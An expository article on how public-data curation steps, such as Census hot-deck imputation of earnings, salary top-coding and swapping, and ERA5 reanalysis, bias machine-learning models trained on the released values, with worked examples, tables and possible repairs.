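# How curation choices in public scientific and statistical datasets shape the models trained on them

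## What happens to public data before a model is trained on them

Public agencies and scientific bodies publish much of the data that researchers use to train machine-learning models, such as household surveys, decades of weather records, storm archives, medical images and databases of protein structures. Few of these datasets contain raw measurements. Before release, staff and software fill gaps, drop records, turn written answers into codes and blur details that could identify a person. A *curation choice* is any decision between measurement and release that changes which records a dataset contains or the values in them.

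Most of these curation choices are sensible, and many are unavoidable. They matter because a model trained on a dataset learns the dataset's conventions along with the facts, and the usual tests do not separate the two.

### One survey record, from interview to file

The Census Bureau runs the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *A History of the Current Population Survey and Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna, 2019) describes a sample of about 60,000 eligible households, each of which stays in for four months, drops out for eight and comes back for four more. The survey represents civilians who live outside institutions, so it has no records for prisoners.

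Suppose an interviewer phones a woman with a very high salary who won't say how many hours she works. Whoever designed the questionnaire software made the first decisions about her record. The software runs some consistency checks during the call and uses several of her answers to classify her as employed, unemployed or outside the labor force, without asking her to choose a category.

Her answers then go to a central computer for further editing, as the Census Bureau's *Reviewing and Revising the Data* describes. The Bureau fills in her missing hours with an estimate. It can also replace an answer she did give with an estimate if that answer is inconsistent with the others. Staff in Jeffersonville, Indiana, use a computerized system to assign an occupation code based on her own description of her job. Later processing classifies her as full-time or part-time, which may depend on the estimated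 hours. Finally, the Bureau gives her a weight, the number of people she represents in the published totals. The weight reflects her chance of selection and is adjusted to account for people who didn't respond and to bring the totals into line with population figures.

To protect privacy, the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board must approve data products before release. The Bureau removes names and addresses, identifies a place only if at least 100,000 people live there, and merges any category that covers fewer than 10,000 people nationwide. It rounds salaries, so $61,480 becomes $61,000, and handles very high salaries separately. It also adds noise to conceal people who would be easy to recognize, such as McKenna's examples of a mother of sextuplets and a ten-year-old in college. McKenna notes that ordinary editing already alters many such cases, which means a check meant to catch mistakes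 sometimes overwrites facts that are unusual but true. The Bureau does not publish how it adds the noise, so outside users cannot remove it.

The rules also change between releases. The Bureau revised its treatment of top salaries in 1996 and again in 2011, so a researcher who combines the annual income files from those decades gets a single salary column in which top salaries have been treated in three different ways.

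Statistical offices elsewhere work in much the same order. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025) is the standard description of the process. The national edition from Saudi Arabia's statistics authority, GASTAT's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model (GSBPM)* (2024), goes from coding through validation, editing and imputation to derived variables, weights and final files. Disclosure control comes in a later phase, so privacy changes affect values that earlier steps may already have altered.

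### Four kinds of curation choice

*Imputation* means filling in a missing value with an estimated or borrowed one. If nobody reads an electricity meter in March, the utility bills an estimate, and March looks like any other month in the customer's history. Weather archives do this on a larger scale. In ERA5, the European record on which most AI weather models train, a physical model computes values for places and hours where nobody took a measurement.

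An *exclusion criterion* is a rule that keeps certain records out of a dataset. Marathon results usually list times only for people who finished, so anyone who knew marathons just from those results would think everybody finishes.

A *label convention* is the rule that turns a measurement or judgment into the value a model learns to predict. If a railway counts a train as on time when it arrives within five minutes of schedule, the railway records a train four minutes late as on time. A model trained on its figures then predicts punctuality by the railway's definition, which passengers may not share.

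A *legacy error* is a mistake in an old dataset that survives in later copies, versions and derived datasets. For example, a cookbook misprints a teaspoon of salt as a tablespoon, and the next edition and a dozen recipe sites repeat the error because their editors chose to reuse the recipe without testing it.

The same operation can affect a model differently depending on the task. A ceiling on recorded salaries is a label convention when the model predicts salary, but it distorts the input when the model uses salary to predict something else.

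### What training does with the released values

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a few to many billions of them. It takes inputs, such as a person's age, occupation and working hours, and returns a prediction, such as a salary. Each training record pairs inputs with the answer the model should give, called the *label*. During *training*, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the labels, computes a penalty for the errors, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the penalty.

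A model could get a low penalty by memorizing its records, so developers keep part of the dataset out of training and check the finished model on it. This check is called a *held-out test*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller or different dataset, starting from what the model learned from the earlier data.

The penalty is often the squared error. Write $X_{\text{released}}$ for the inputs in the published file, $Y_{\text{released}}$ for the published label, $f$ for the model and $E$ for an average over records. Training looks for the $f$ that minimizes

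$$E\big[(Y_{\text{released}} - f(X_{\text{released}}))^2\big].$$

Now let $m(x)$ be the average published label among records whose inputs are $x$. The penalty splits exactly into two terms:

$$E\big[(Y_{\text{released}} - m(X_{\text{released}}))^2\big] + E\big[(m(X_{\text{released}}) - f(X_{\text{released}}))^2\big].$$

The left-hand term is the scatter of labels around their own average, and no choice of model reduces it. The right-hand term reaches zero only when $f$ equals $m$. So, given enough records, a flexible enough model and training that works, the predictions approach

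$$E[Y_{\text{released}} \mid X_{\text{released}}],$$

the average released value given the released inputs. The true value appears nowhere in the derivation. How far the model ends up from the truth, for people with a given set of inputs, is

$$E[Y_{\text{released}} \mid X_{\text{released}}] - E[Y_{\text{true}} \mid X_{\text{released}}] = E[Y_{\text{released}} - Y_{\text{true}} \mid X_{\text{released}}].$$

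If curation raises or lowers the labels for a group of people on average, the model's average prediction for that group shifts by the same amount. If the changes cancel out, as with noise that raises and lowers values equally, the model still predicts the true average.

In the simplest case, an agency records every value above 100 as 100. If a person's true value is 120, a well-trained model predicts 100 for her, because people like her are all recorded as 100. The agency applied the same rule to the held-out records, so the test label is also 100, and the measured error is zero even though the real error is 20.

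The problem gets slightly worse when the inputs don't determine the value. Suppose half the people with certain inputs have a true value of 80 and half have 120, for an average of 100. The file records the 120s as 100, which lowers the average to 90, so the model learns to predict 90.

| Prediction | Mean squared error on the held-out test | Mean squared error on the true values |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 500 |
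| 100 | 200 | 400 |

Training loss and test scores both measure distance from the released values, so a developer choosing between two models by their test scores would discard the one closer to the real-world values. The loss falls as it should, the test score looks good, and the influence of curation goes unnoticed. Finding the missing 20 requires a value from outside the file.

The Census Bureau's ceiling on an income item affects the top 0.5 percent of all values or the top 3 percent of nonzero values, whichever is larger. McKenna writes that the Bureau originally replaced every value above the ceiling with the ceiling value. With a ceiling of $100,000, for example, salaries of $110,000, $120,000 and $160,000 would all become $100,000. From 1996 the Bureau used the mean of the values above the ceiling, so all three would become $130,000. This preserves the overall average, but a model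 whose inputs distinguish the lowest earner from the highest still learns $130,000 for both, which is $20,000 too much for the lowest and $30,000 too little for the highest.

Since 2011 the Bureau has ranked the high earners in the annual income file and swapped values between those close in rank. This keeps the spread of salaries nearly intact and should cause much smaller errors than capping them. Swapping is also harder to notice, because the swapped values look like ordinary salaries, while capping at 100 leaves a cluster of identical values that is visible on any chart. The Bureau keeps the width of the swapping band confidential, so an outsider can't compute how much swapping affects a given model.

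### How this differs from sampling error and from poisoning

Sampling error comes from which households happen to be in the survey, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple average, four times as many households cut it in half. The gap caused by the capped values stays at 20 whether the file has a thousand records or a billion. A larger file only makes the model's estimate vary less around 100.

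Data poisoning is closer to curation in how it works. An attacker plants or alters training records so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants, and the training program handles a poisoned label and a capped label identically. But a curator follows a general rule for an ordinary reason, such as a legal duty of confidentiality, and usually publishes at least an outline of the rule. Curation involves no attacker to catch, and checks that search for out-of-place records are poorly suited to detecting it, because a record that follows the file's own rule is not out of place.

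### Why the matter is growing

An economist who sees that pile of salaries at 100 can look up the documentation, but a training program uses the column as it is. In its July 2026 call for proposals, *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) notes that scientists have mostly curated data for people or simple scripts, and that an AI system is now sometimes a dataset's first user. The agency expects to spend $60 million to $100 million on 25 to 50 awards. Grantees may merge, harmonize and augment existing datasets, and the work may "correct noise, partial observations or other gaps." Collecting new data is out of scope, so the money will go almost entirely to curation. Applicants must plan for the integrity of the data, and NSF gives better provenance, meaning a record of where data came from, as one way to protect it.

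The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump created it with an executive order of November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order makes the Department of Energy responsible for a platform that will use federal scientific datasets to train foundation models, which are large general models that others adapt to specific tasks, often by fine-tuning. A convention in the underlying data can thus pass into many later models whose developers never handled the original file. The order also gave the Secretary of Energy 120 days to identify an initial set of data and models, a task that includes digitizing and standardizing the data and tracking their provenance.

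By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission, with commitments of over $5 billion. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the data include long-running health studies, the Environmental Protection Agency's chemical monitoring, veterans' electronic health records and more than 150 petabytes from NASA's telescopes and spacecraft. Clinicians wrote the veterans' records to treat patients, while other projects build data specifically for models. For example, one award in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training.

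*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after the mission's first year. Data preparation is lagging. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, spoke of "a huge amount of effort that is still required" to make existing datasets AI-ready, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Congress had not yet approved the mission's 2027 funding when he spoke. Fermilab (2026), the particle physics laboratory, defines "AI-ready" data as accessible and well organized, and notes that raw instrument data often lack the structure and descriptive information that models need. Somebody has to add that structure, and each way of adding it involves different decisions.

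Archivists use a written appraisal policy to record why they keep or discard material, a practice that would also help document the choices made in preparing training data. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) found this step missing from machine-learning work, where many subfields gather as much data as they can. They scored the documentation of 25 machine-learning datasets against archival standards and concluded that researchers in the field struggle to apply those standards.

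A dedicated group within the Genesis Mission now converts raw data into usable files through a mix of automated and human-guided processes. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team* sets the goal that data should carry traceability information. The level of detail will matter a good deal, because a note on the history of a whole file is of little use when a single value has been estimated. If a woman declined to give her hours and the file contains an estimate instead, a user needs to know that the number in her row is an estimate.

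## Missing survey answers filled in by the publisher

Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Trouble in the Tails?*, put nonresponse in the Current Population Survey at 3 to 5 percent for questions about hours and weeks worked, and at 25 percent for earnings by 2015. The Census Bureau fills in each missing answer with one from another person, called the *donor*. Statisticians call this method a *hot deck*.

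A donated value looks ordinary because a real person reported it. But it reflects only the traits that the donor and recipient share, and the Bureau can match people on only a limited number of them.

### How the Bureau finds a donor

The Bureau asks about annual earnings every March in a supplement to the survey. It has used a hot deck to fill in missing income since 1962, and the current version has changed little since 1989, according to *Using Matched Household and Administrative Data to Measure Response Bias in Earnings* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2014).

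When a married accountant describes her job but won't say what it pays, the software first puts her into one of 12 *allocation groups*, according to which answers are missing. People who withheld only the earnings from their longest job form one group, and people who also withheld the details of that job form another. The software then looks for someone who reported earnings and shares her sex, age band, occupation and many other traits. If nobody fits, it drops some of the traits, merges categories in others, and searches again. It then copies the earnings of the first available match into her record.

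*Match Bias or Nonignorable Nonresponse?* (Hokayem, Raghunathan and Rothbaum, 2017) lists the levels of this search when only the earnings from a person's longest job are missing.

| Level | What the software matches on | Possible combinations | Share of missing earners matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 variables, with 528 occupations | 620,786,073,600 | 6.8% |
| 2 | Drops children and spouse's work status | 17,031,168,000 | 14.6% |
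| 3 | Drops marital status, region and other earnings; 66 occupations | 3,801,600 | 52.7% |
| 4 | Drops race and type of residence | 456,192 | 12.7% |
| 5 | Drops age and receipt of transfer payments | 50,688 | 8.2% |
| 6 | Sex, schooling, weeks worked and class of worker only | 96 | 5.0% |

The 2011 survey covered about 200,000 people, so nearly all of the 620 billion combinations of characteristics at the strictest matching level are empty. Just over half of the people with missing earnings get a donor at level 3, where the software no longer matches on marital status or region. For about a quarter of people with missing earnings, it ignores race as well. At level 6 it also ignores occupation, so the accountant's earnings could come from a woman in any line of work with similar schooling, a similar number of weeks worked and the same broad class of worker. The Bureau doesn't publish the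 level of each match, so users of the file can't tell which characteristics the software ignored.

When a household answers the monthly survey but refuses the entire March supplement, the Bureau copies a similar household's whole supplement. These *whole imputes* made up about 10 percent of the supplement's records in the years that Bollinger and colleagues' 2014 paper covers.

### How many earnings are borrowed

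In the 1980s, 12 to 15 percent of workers in the survey didn't report their earnings (Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak, *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, 2025). From 2005 to 2010, the rate among full-time, year-round workers was 19.5 percent for men and 19.3 percent for women. By 2015, skipped questions and whole imputes together affected 43 percent of workers in the March file. The monthly file, which records earnings from the main job in the previous week, was missing more than 35 percent of earnings, and the much larger American Community Survey (ACS) was missing about 20 percent.

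More recent figures are less specific. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Item Allocation Rates*, the overall allocation rate for ACS questions about people rose from 12.3 percent in 2020 to 13.7 percent in 2024, but this rate includes many questions that are easier to answer than those about earnings. Rothbaum, in *Discussion of: Challenges in Measuring Income and Poverty*, reports that almost 45 percent of the income behind the official poverty estimate is imputed, though his data end in 2017. He also reports that refusals to take the monthly survey at all tripled between 2013 and 2024, so the supply of donors is probably not improving.

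### Why differences between groups shrink

Labor economists who want to know how much more union members earn than similar nonunion workers need the monthly file, because the March supplement doesn't record union membership. The monthly file's hot deck is also simpler than the supplement's. Bollinger and Hirsch (2010), in *Is Earnings Nonresponse Ignorable?*, describe a grid of 14,976 cells, one for each combination of sex, age band, race, education group, occupation group, hours, and receipt of tips, overtime or commissions. Each cell holds the earnings of the latest respondent with that combination, and anyone in the cell who declines to answer receives that value. If the combination is rare, the value may be months or years old.

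Union membership is not on the list of characteristics used to match workers, so a union member who skips the earnings question usually gets a nonunion worker's earnings, and a nonunion worker who skips it sometimes gets a union member's. This shrinks the measured earnings gap between the two groups. In *Match bias in wage gap estimates due to earnings imputation*, Hirsch and Schumacher (2004) named this effect *match bias* and showed that the proportional shrinkage equals the sum of the two mismatch rates.

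To see why, let $G$ be the true gap in average log wages between union and nonunion workers. Suppose a share $a$ of all union members have a nonunion donor, and a share $b$ of all nonunion workers have a union donor. If the donors are otherwise typical, the recorded union average is too low by $aG$ and the recorded nonunion average is too high by $bG$. That leaves a gap of

$$G_{\text{released}} = G - aG - bG = G(1-a-b).$$

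Now suppose the true gap is 0.20 (a union premium of about 22 percent), 30 percent of each group have imputed earnings, and 15 percent of workers belong to a union. If the software ignores membership when it picks donors, 85 percent of the imputed union members get nonunion earnings, so $a = 0.30 \times 0.85 = 0.255$. Similarly, $b = 0.30 \times 0.15 = 0.045$. The released gap is

$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.255 - 0.045) = 0.14,$$

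or a premium of about 15 percent. The mismatch rates add up to 0.30, the share of imputed earnings, and they would do so whatever the union share. If 40 percent of workers belonged to a union, for example, the rates would be 0.18 and 0.12.

Bollinger and Hirsch report that the union wage gap shrank by more than 25 percent in a sample with 28.7 percent of earnings imputed, which is close to the imputed share. Workers are matched to donors partly by occupation, and union membership varies by occupation, so union members probably got a few more union donors than they would have by chance. Hirsch and Schumacher found that imputation lowered estimates of the union premium by about 5 percentage points for the years up to 2001. Estimates for immigrants, Hispanic workers and married people shrink for the same reason.

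This can happen even when nonrespondents are similar to respondents. In the example, the people who skipped the question earned the same on average as those who answered it.

### What a model learns from the borrowed earnings

As the previous section showed, a model that predicts log wages from union membership will approach each group's average released value. If we set the true nonunion average to zero, the released averages are 0.149 for union members and 0.009 for everyone else. The table compares a model that predicts the released averages with one that predicts the true averages. "Extra error" means mean squared error above the lowest possible for a model that uses only union membership.

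| Gap the model predicts | Union prediction | Nonunion prediction | Extra error on released earnings | Extra error on true earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.149 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.00046 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.00046 | 0 |

The model with the wrong gap scores slightly better on a held-out test from the released file, because 30 percent of the test labels also come from donors. The difference between the two models is roughly a thousandth of the variance in men's log wages, which was about 0.43 in Bollinger and colleagues' 2014 sample (a standard deviation of 0.652). A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would call the models tied, even though one of them understates the union gap by 30 percent.

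Copying also makes the test set less independent of the training set than it looks. A random split can put a donor in the training set and the recipient in the test set, with identical earnings and many of the same traits. A model that has memorized the donor's earnings then gets credit for predicting the recipient's, even though the recipient's actual earnings are unknown.

### When the match is only approximate

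The hot deck does match on education, but the monthly file uses only three education groups. A nonrespondent with a two-year associate degree may get the earnings of someone with only a high school diploma. Bollinger and Hirsch estimated that an associate degree raises men's log wages by 0.127 over a high school diploma when they left out imputed earners, and by 0.093 when they included them. The bachelor's degree estimate hardly changed, from 0.301 to 0.296. Imputation instead overstates the value of a GED, a high school equivalency certificate, because the donors for GED holders usually have a regular diploma or some college.

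Bollinger and Hirsch (2006), in *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey*, found that imputation also makes earnings profiles too flat within schooling and age categories and makes them jump at the edges. Suppose log wages rise by 0.01 with each year of age, 30 percent of earnings are imputed, and the hot deck copies each missing value from a donor in the same ten-year age band. The donor can be any age in the band, so imputed earnings don't rise with age inside it, and the recorded slope there falls to 0.007. At the boundary between bands, the average donor becomes ten years older, and average recorded log wages jump by $0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$, or three years' worth of growth.

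A straight-line regression would smooth over most of that jump. Decision-tree models, which are common for tabular data, split records at thresholds, so they could learn the jump as if employers really gave people a raise at that age. A more flexible model can therefore reproduce the Bureau's categories more closely.

### When people with unusual earnings don't answer

The harm missing answers do depends on why they are missing. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Values are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the data, as in the union example. They are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on things the file records. Fan's example is a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women, but heavy men do so no more often than light men. If the chance of a gap depends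 on the missing value itself, the values are *missing not at random*, and the hot deck has no good source of donors.

Checking this for earnings requires knowing what nonrespondents earn. For a 2014 paper, Bollinger and colleagues linked 287,704 full-time workers in the March survey to their Social Security earnings records. Men's nonresponse was roughly constant from the 20th to the 95th percentile of wages and higher at both ends. Women's nonresponse was especially high at the bottom and rose at the top only in the highest percentile. Men and women at the same wage had similar nonresponse rates, so most of the difference between them comes from women being concentrated in low-paid work.

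Men who didn't answer averaged $29.06 an hour in the earnings records, but the hot deck assigned them an average of $26.81. The Bureau matches on sex at every level of the search, but this didn't prevent the shortfall, because a man with very high earnings can only be assigned the earnings of a man who reported his. For women who didn't answer, the imputed average was too high, at $20.22 compared with $19.31 in the records. But women who did answer also reported about a dollar more than their records showed, so the hot deck may not be the cause.

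These results overturned a 2010 estimate by Bollinger and Hirsch, who had no access to earnings records and inferred nonrespondents' earnings from differences in response rates between survey months. They concluded that nonresponse made men's average earnings look about 9 percent too low. The linked records instead implied that, for workers with comparable traits, the average was about 0.6 percent too high for men and 1.6 percent too high for women. The linked data deserve more weight because they contain the nonrespondents' earnings, while the earlier method had to assume a particular statistical form for those earnings.

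A small error in the average can hide large errors at the extremes. In *Trouble in the Tails?*, Bollinger and colleagues found that, among very high or very low earners, nonresponse biases estimates of the earnings gaps between sexes, races and education levels by upward of 20 percent. Nonresponse also accounts for a third to a half of the difference between inequality as measured in the survey and in the earnings records. A model that predicts typical pay can tolerate these errors, but they are a bigger problem for one meant to identify poor households, because many of the people it most needs to learn from have someone else's earnings in their records.

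Earnings records are imperfect too, since they miss pay that employers never report. Persuading more people to answer the survey might not help much. Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak found that people who answered the earnings question in only one of two years answered less accurately than those who answered in both. As nonresponse rose, the remaining answers became somewhat more accurate, apparently because the least reliable reporters stopped answering.

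Households that refuse the whole survey don't appear in the file. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) linked addresses to tax data and found that median earnings differed significantly between responding and nonresponding households in every year from 2020 to 2024. The Bureau adjusts for the missing households with weights, which affect a model only if its developer uses them in training.

### What allocation flags make possible

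An *allocation flag* is a column that shows whether a value was reported or imputed. The March file has one flag, I-ERNVAL, for earnings from the longest job and another, I-WSVAL, for earnings from other jobs. Bollinger and colleagues counted a worker's earnings as imputed if either flag marked an imputed value.

A developer can use the flags to test for match bias in a few minutes. In the union example, the gap is 0.20 among reported earnings and zero among imputed ones, which would be hard to explain without match bias. Scoring the two models only on reported earnings also reverses their ranking, putting the model with the true gap first. The developer can also give the model the flag as an input and always set it to "reported" when making predictions. A flexible enough model then learns a separate gap for each kind of record and uses the correct one for its predictions.

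Flags also let researchers measure how much damage imputation does. In *Imputation-Powered Inference*, Zhao and Candès (2025) studied the relationship between schooling and income in ACS data, controlling for age. They took records with no imputed entries, so that they knew the true values, and hid about 20 percent of the entries in patterns copied from the real gaps. A machine-learning method filled in the blanks using 14 other variables, such as sex, marital status and disability. They then calculated a 90 percent confidence interval for the schooling effect and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The intervals should have captured the true effect about 90 percent of the time, but they captured it less than 20 percent of the time when Zhao and Candès treated the filled-in values as real.

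Their remedy is to measure the damage on complete records and subtract it. They hide entries in the complete records, fill them in with the same method, and see how far the result moves:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{imputed}} + \big(L_{\text{complete}} - L_{\text{complete, hidden and refilled}}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the average penalty for errors on each set of records. In the full method, weights control how much each pattern of gaps counts. The corrected intervals reached the intended 90 percent coverage and were as narrow as two to four times as many complete records would have made them. But the theory covers simple quantities such as an average or a regression coefficient, not a neural network with millions of parameters. The experiment also hid entries completely at random, whereas people's decisions to withhold their earnings are not random in this way. *A Total Statistical Error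 Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) sets up the harder test, with 840,402 Australian census records and gaps that depend on the missing values.

All of this depends on the developer having the allocation flags, which machine learning datasets often omit. Adult, a widely used extract from the 1994 Current Population Survey, has 14 input columns and no allocation flags. The newer Folktables package downloads ACS files that include the flags, but its ready-made income task uses ten inputs, none of which are flags. Folktables users can add the flags back with a little extra code, but Adult users would have to match the records to the original survey file.

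### Repairs before training

The simplest repair is to drop every record with imputed earnings. This assumes that earnings are missing at random, meaning that people who answered resemble those who didn't once the model accounts for their other traits. Bollinger and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2014 paper using earnings records for both groups. A wage equation estimated from respondents alone overpredicted average pay by about 0.7 percent for men and 1.5 percent for women. These errors are small compared with a union wage gap that is 30 percent too narrow.

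Dropping incomplete records can discard much of a dataset when the inputs have gaps too. If each of 15 columns were missing 8 percent of its values independently, only about 29 percent of records would be complete. Real gaps tend to occur together, so the loss would be smaller, but a developer may still do better to drop only the records with imputed labels and handle imputed inputs another way.

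Dropping people who didn't answer also changes who is in the dataset. If half the workers in big cities answer the question and nearly everyone in small towns does, the remaining records overrepresent small towns. Reweighting corrects for this by counting each big-city respondent twice. The developer has to use recorded traits to estimate each person's chance of answering, and reweighting can't represent a group in which nobody answers. Bollinger and Hirsch called reweighting attractive in their 2006 paper, but according to the 2014 paper it rarely makes much difference in practice.

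A researcher who wants to keep every record can correct the estimates instead. In the union example, this means dividing 0.14 by 0.70. The 2006 paper derives a general formula for regression coefficients, which also handles approximate matches such as broad education groups. The formula assumes that average earnings among people with the same recorded traits don't depend on whether they answered. It corrects the coefficients but not the records, so it doesn't help someone training a neural network on those records.

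The most laborious option is to erase the imputed values and fill them in again using every variable that the model will use. This requires a good imputation model and earnings that are missing at random. If a developer later adds a variable that the imputation left out, match bias returns for that variable.

According to the 2014 paper, all four repairs remove most of the match bias and give very similar results, so the easiest is good enough for many purposes. None of them corrects for people who don't answer *because* of what they earn. *Trouble in the Tails?* shows that users of the public file can get close to the true distribution of earnings by modeling both earnings and the decision to answer. But match bias is usually the more urgent problem. Bollinger and Hirsch's estimate for associate degrees rose from 0.093 to 0.127 when they dropped imputed earnings, and fell only to 0.120 when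 they also corrected for who chose to answer.

### How a different imputation changes the results by group

Hokayem and colleagues tried replacing the hot deck in the 2011 March survey with regression models that could draw on many more variables, fitted separately by race and sex. In another version they added earnings records, giving the models more than 3,000 potential predictors.

| | Hot deck | More variables | More variables and earnings records |
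|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate, everyone | 15.1% | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| Poverty rate, non-Hispanic white | 9.9% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Poverty rate, Black | 27.4% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Poverty rate, children | 22.1% | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| Share of income going to the top 1 percent | 7.8% | 12.9% | 14.9% |

All three columns use the same survey answers, but the method of filling the gaps changes the Black poverty rate by more than two percentage points and the white rate by about half a point. The rate for children falls, and Hokayem and colleagues point out that the hot deck had ignored the presence of children when choosing donors for 93 percent of missing earners. Adding the earnings records does not significantly change the poverty rates, but it further raises the top 1 percent's share of income, as one would expect if very high earners tend not to answer.

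Hokayem and colleagues compared published statistics and did not train predictive models, so they did not measure prediction errors by group. But a model that predicts poverty and has race among its inputs will approach the released poverty rate for each racial group. If trained on the hot deck version, it would likely predict a poverty rate 2.4 points lower for Black people, but only 0.6 points lower for white people, than if trained on the version with more variables.

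Better imputation does not always bring the data closer to the truth, because the answers people do give can also be wrong. According to Rothbaum, skipped income questions make the poverty rate look 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. But people aged 65 and over underreport their income, which makes their poverty rate look about 2.5 points too high. Hokayem and colleagues' improved imputation raised that group's rate from 9.0 to 9.3 percent, and to 10.0 percent with earnings records. Those changes are not statistically significant, but they move the rate further from the truth if underreporting is the larger error.

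Rothbaum works on a Census Bureau project that tries to correct these errors at the same time by combining the survey with tax, Social Security and other records. Planned improvements include using machine learning to impute missing answers. If a model were trained on data from such a project, some of its labels would then be another model's predictions.

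## Weather records computed by a physical model

Most AI weather models are trained on the output of another model, in a dataset called ERA5. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it for the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a gridded history of the weather made by fitting a physical forecast model to past observations. It has hourly values from January 1940 onward, on a 31-kilometer grid with 137 levels between the ground and a height of 80 kilometers.

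*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind model of the same name, trained on 39 years of ERA5 at six-hour intervals. Each time step has 235,680,480 values, so the training data contain about 13 trillion numbers. According to Hersbach (2023), ECMWF had used about 130 billion observations for the whole of ERA5 by late 2023. That is roughly one observation for every hundred numbers in the training data, and the physical model has to supply the rest.

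### How ERA5 fills the grid

ECMWF reconstructs past weather in 12-hour windows, from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC the next day. A short forecast from the previous window gives a first guess of the weather everywhere. Software then adjusts the starting state so that the forecast model, run forward from it, stays close to both the observations in the window and the first guess.

Take a single temperature. Let $f$ be the first guess at the start of the window, $y_t$ a measurement at time $t$, and $M_t(x)$ the temperature that the forecast model reaches at time $t$ if it starts from $x$. ECMWF's method, called 4D-Var, looks for the $x$ that minimizes

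$$\frac{(x-f)^2}{\sigma_f^2} + \sum_t \frac{(y_t - M_t(x))^2}{\sigma_o^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ are the typical errors of the first guess and of the measurements, so the more reliable one gets more weight. If the first guess is 10°C, a single thermometer reads 12°C at the start of the window, and both are equally reliable, the answer is 11°C. Without the thermometer, the sum has no terms, so the answer is the first guess, 10°C.

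The real calculation adjusts the whole atmosphere at once. A measurement also corrects the values around it, because ECMWF specifies how forecast errors in different places are correlated. Every grid point gets a value, even if nobody measured anything nearby. Some of these values describe air that doesn't exist. In high mountains, the level where the pressure is 850 hectopascals (usually about 1.5 kilometers above sea level) would be underground, but ERA5 still has a temperature for it. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, leaves such points out of its scores.

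This is also imputation, though usually much better than filling in a missing salary with another respondent's, because physics and neighboring measurements limit what the weather could have been. But ERA5 has no equivalent of the survey's allocation flag. Nearly every value blends forecast and measurement, so the values can't be cleanly divided into reported and imputed. The closest substitute is a set of uncertainty estimates, which ECMWF publishes at lower resolution than the data.

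### What an AI model inherits from the forecast model

Suppose the forecast model's first guess is one degree too cold in some region. ERA5 will be half a degree too cold on average where a thermometer as reliable as the guess corrects it, and a full degree too cold where nobody took measurements. An AI model trained on ERA5 learns both errors, and testing it on a held-out year of ERA5 won't reveal them because that year contains the same errors.

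ERA5's forecast model is the version of ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) that was in operation in 2016 (Hersbach 2020). Some of the model's biases remain in ERA5 after its output is fitted to observations. Bland, Methven and Forbes compared ECMWF's operational analyses, its estimates of the current weather, with weather-balloon measurements to study the analyses' excess moisture in the lowest stratosphere. *Vertical structure of the lower-stratospheric moist bias in the ERA5 reanalysis* (Krüger, Schäfler and colleagues, 2022) examines the same bias in ERA5.

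Other errors come from what the forecast model leaves out. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERA5 uses fixed land-use maps, so it misses the effects of deforestation in the Amazon and shows weaker climate trends there than ground stations do. The paper calls an AI system trained on such data a "model-of-a-model" and points out that the physical model has the most influence where observations are sparse, as they are in much of the tropics.

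Rasp and colleagues found that the old forecast model affected the AI models' scores. When they plotted errors every six hours, relative to those of ECMWF's own forecasts, the curves zigzagged. The ERA5 states at 00 and 06 UTC lie in the same assimilation window, so an AI model only has to imitate the 2016 IFS to get from one to the other. The step from 06 to 12 UTC crosses the window boundary at 09 UTC, so the model also has to predict how a new batch of observations will change the estimate, which is harder, and the scores get worse. Forecasts that start at 06 or 18 UTC should show the opposite pattern.

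### Observations from after the starting time

4D-Var fits a whole time window at once, so most ERA5 states draw on measurements made after the time they describe. HRES, ECMWF's main operational forecast in these comparisons, also has some of this *look-ahead*, because ECMWF takes in observations for three hours after the nominal start and releases the forecast a few hours later.

| Starting time (UTC) | ERA5 window | Later observations in ERA5 | Later observations in HRES |
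|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 21 to 09 | up to 9 hours | up to 3 hours |
| 06 | 21 to 09 | up to 3 hours | up to 3 hours |
| 12 | 09 to 21 | up to 9 hours | up to 3 hours |
| 18 | 09 to 21 | up to 3 hours | up to 3 hours |

An AI forecast that starts from ERA5 at midnight draws on measurements from as late as nine that morning. If a storm changes course at five, the starting state can already reflect the change.

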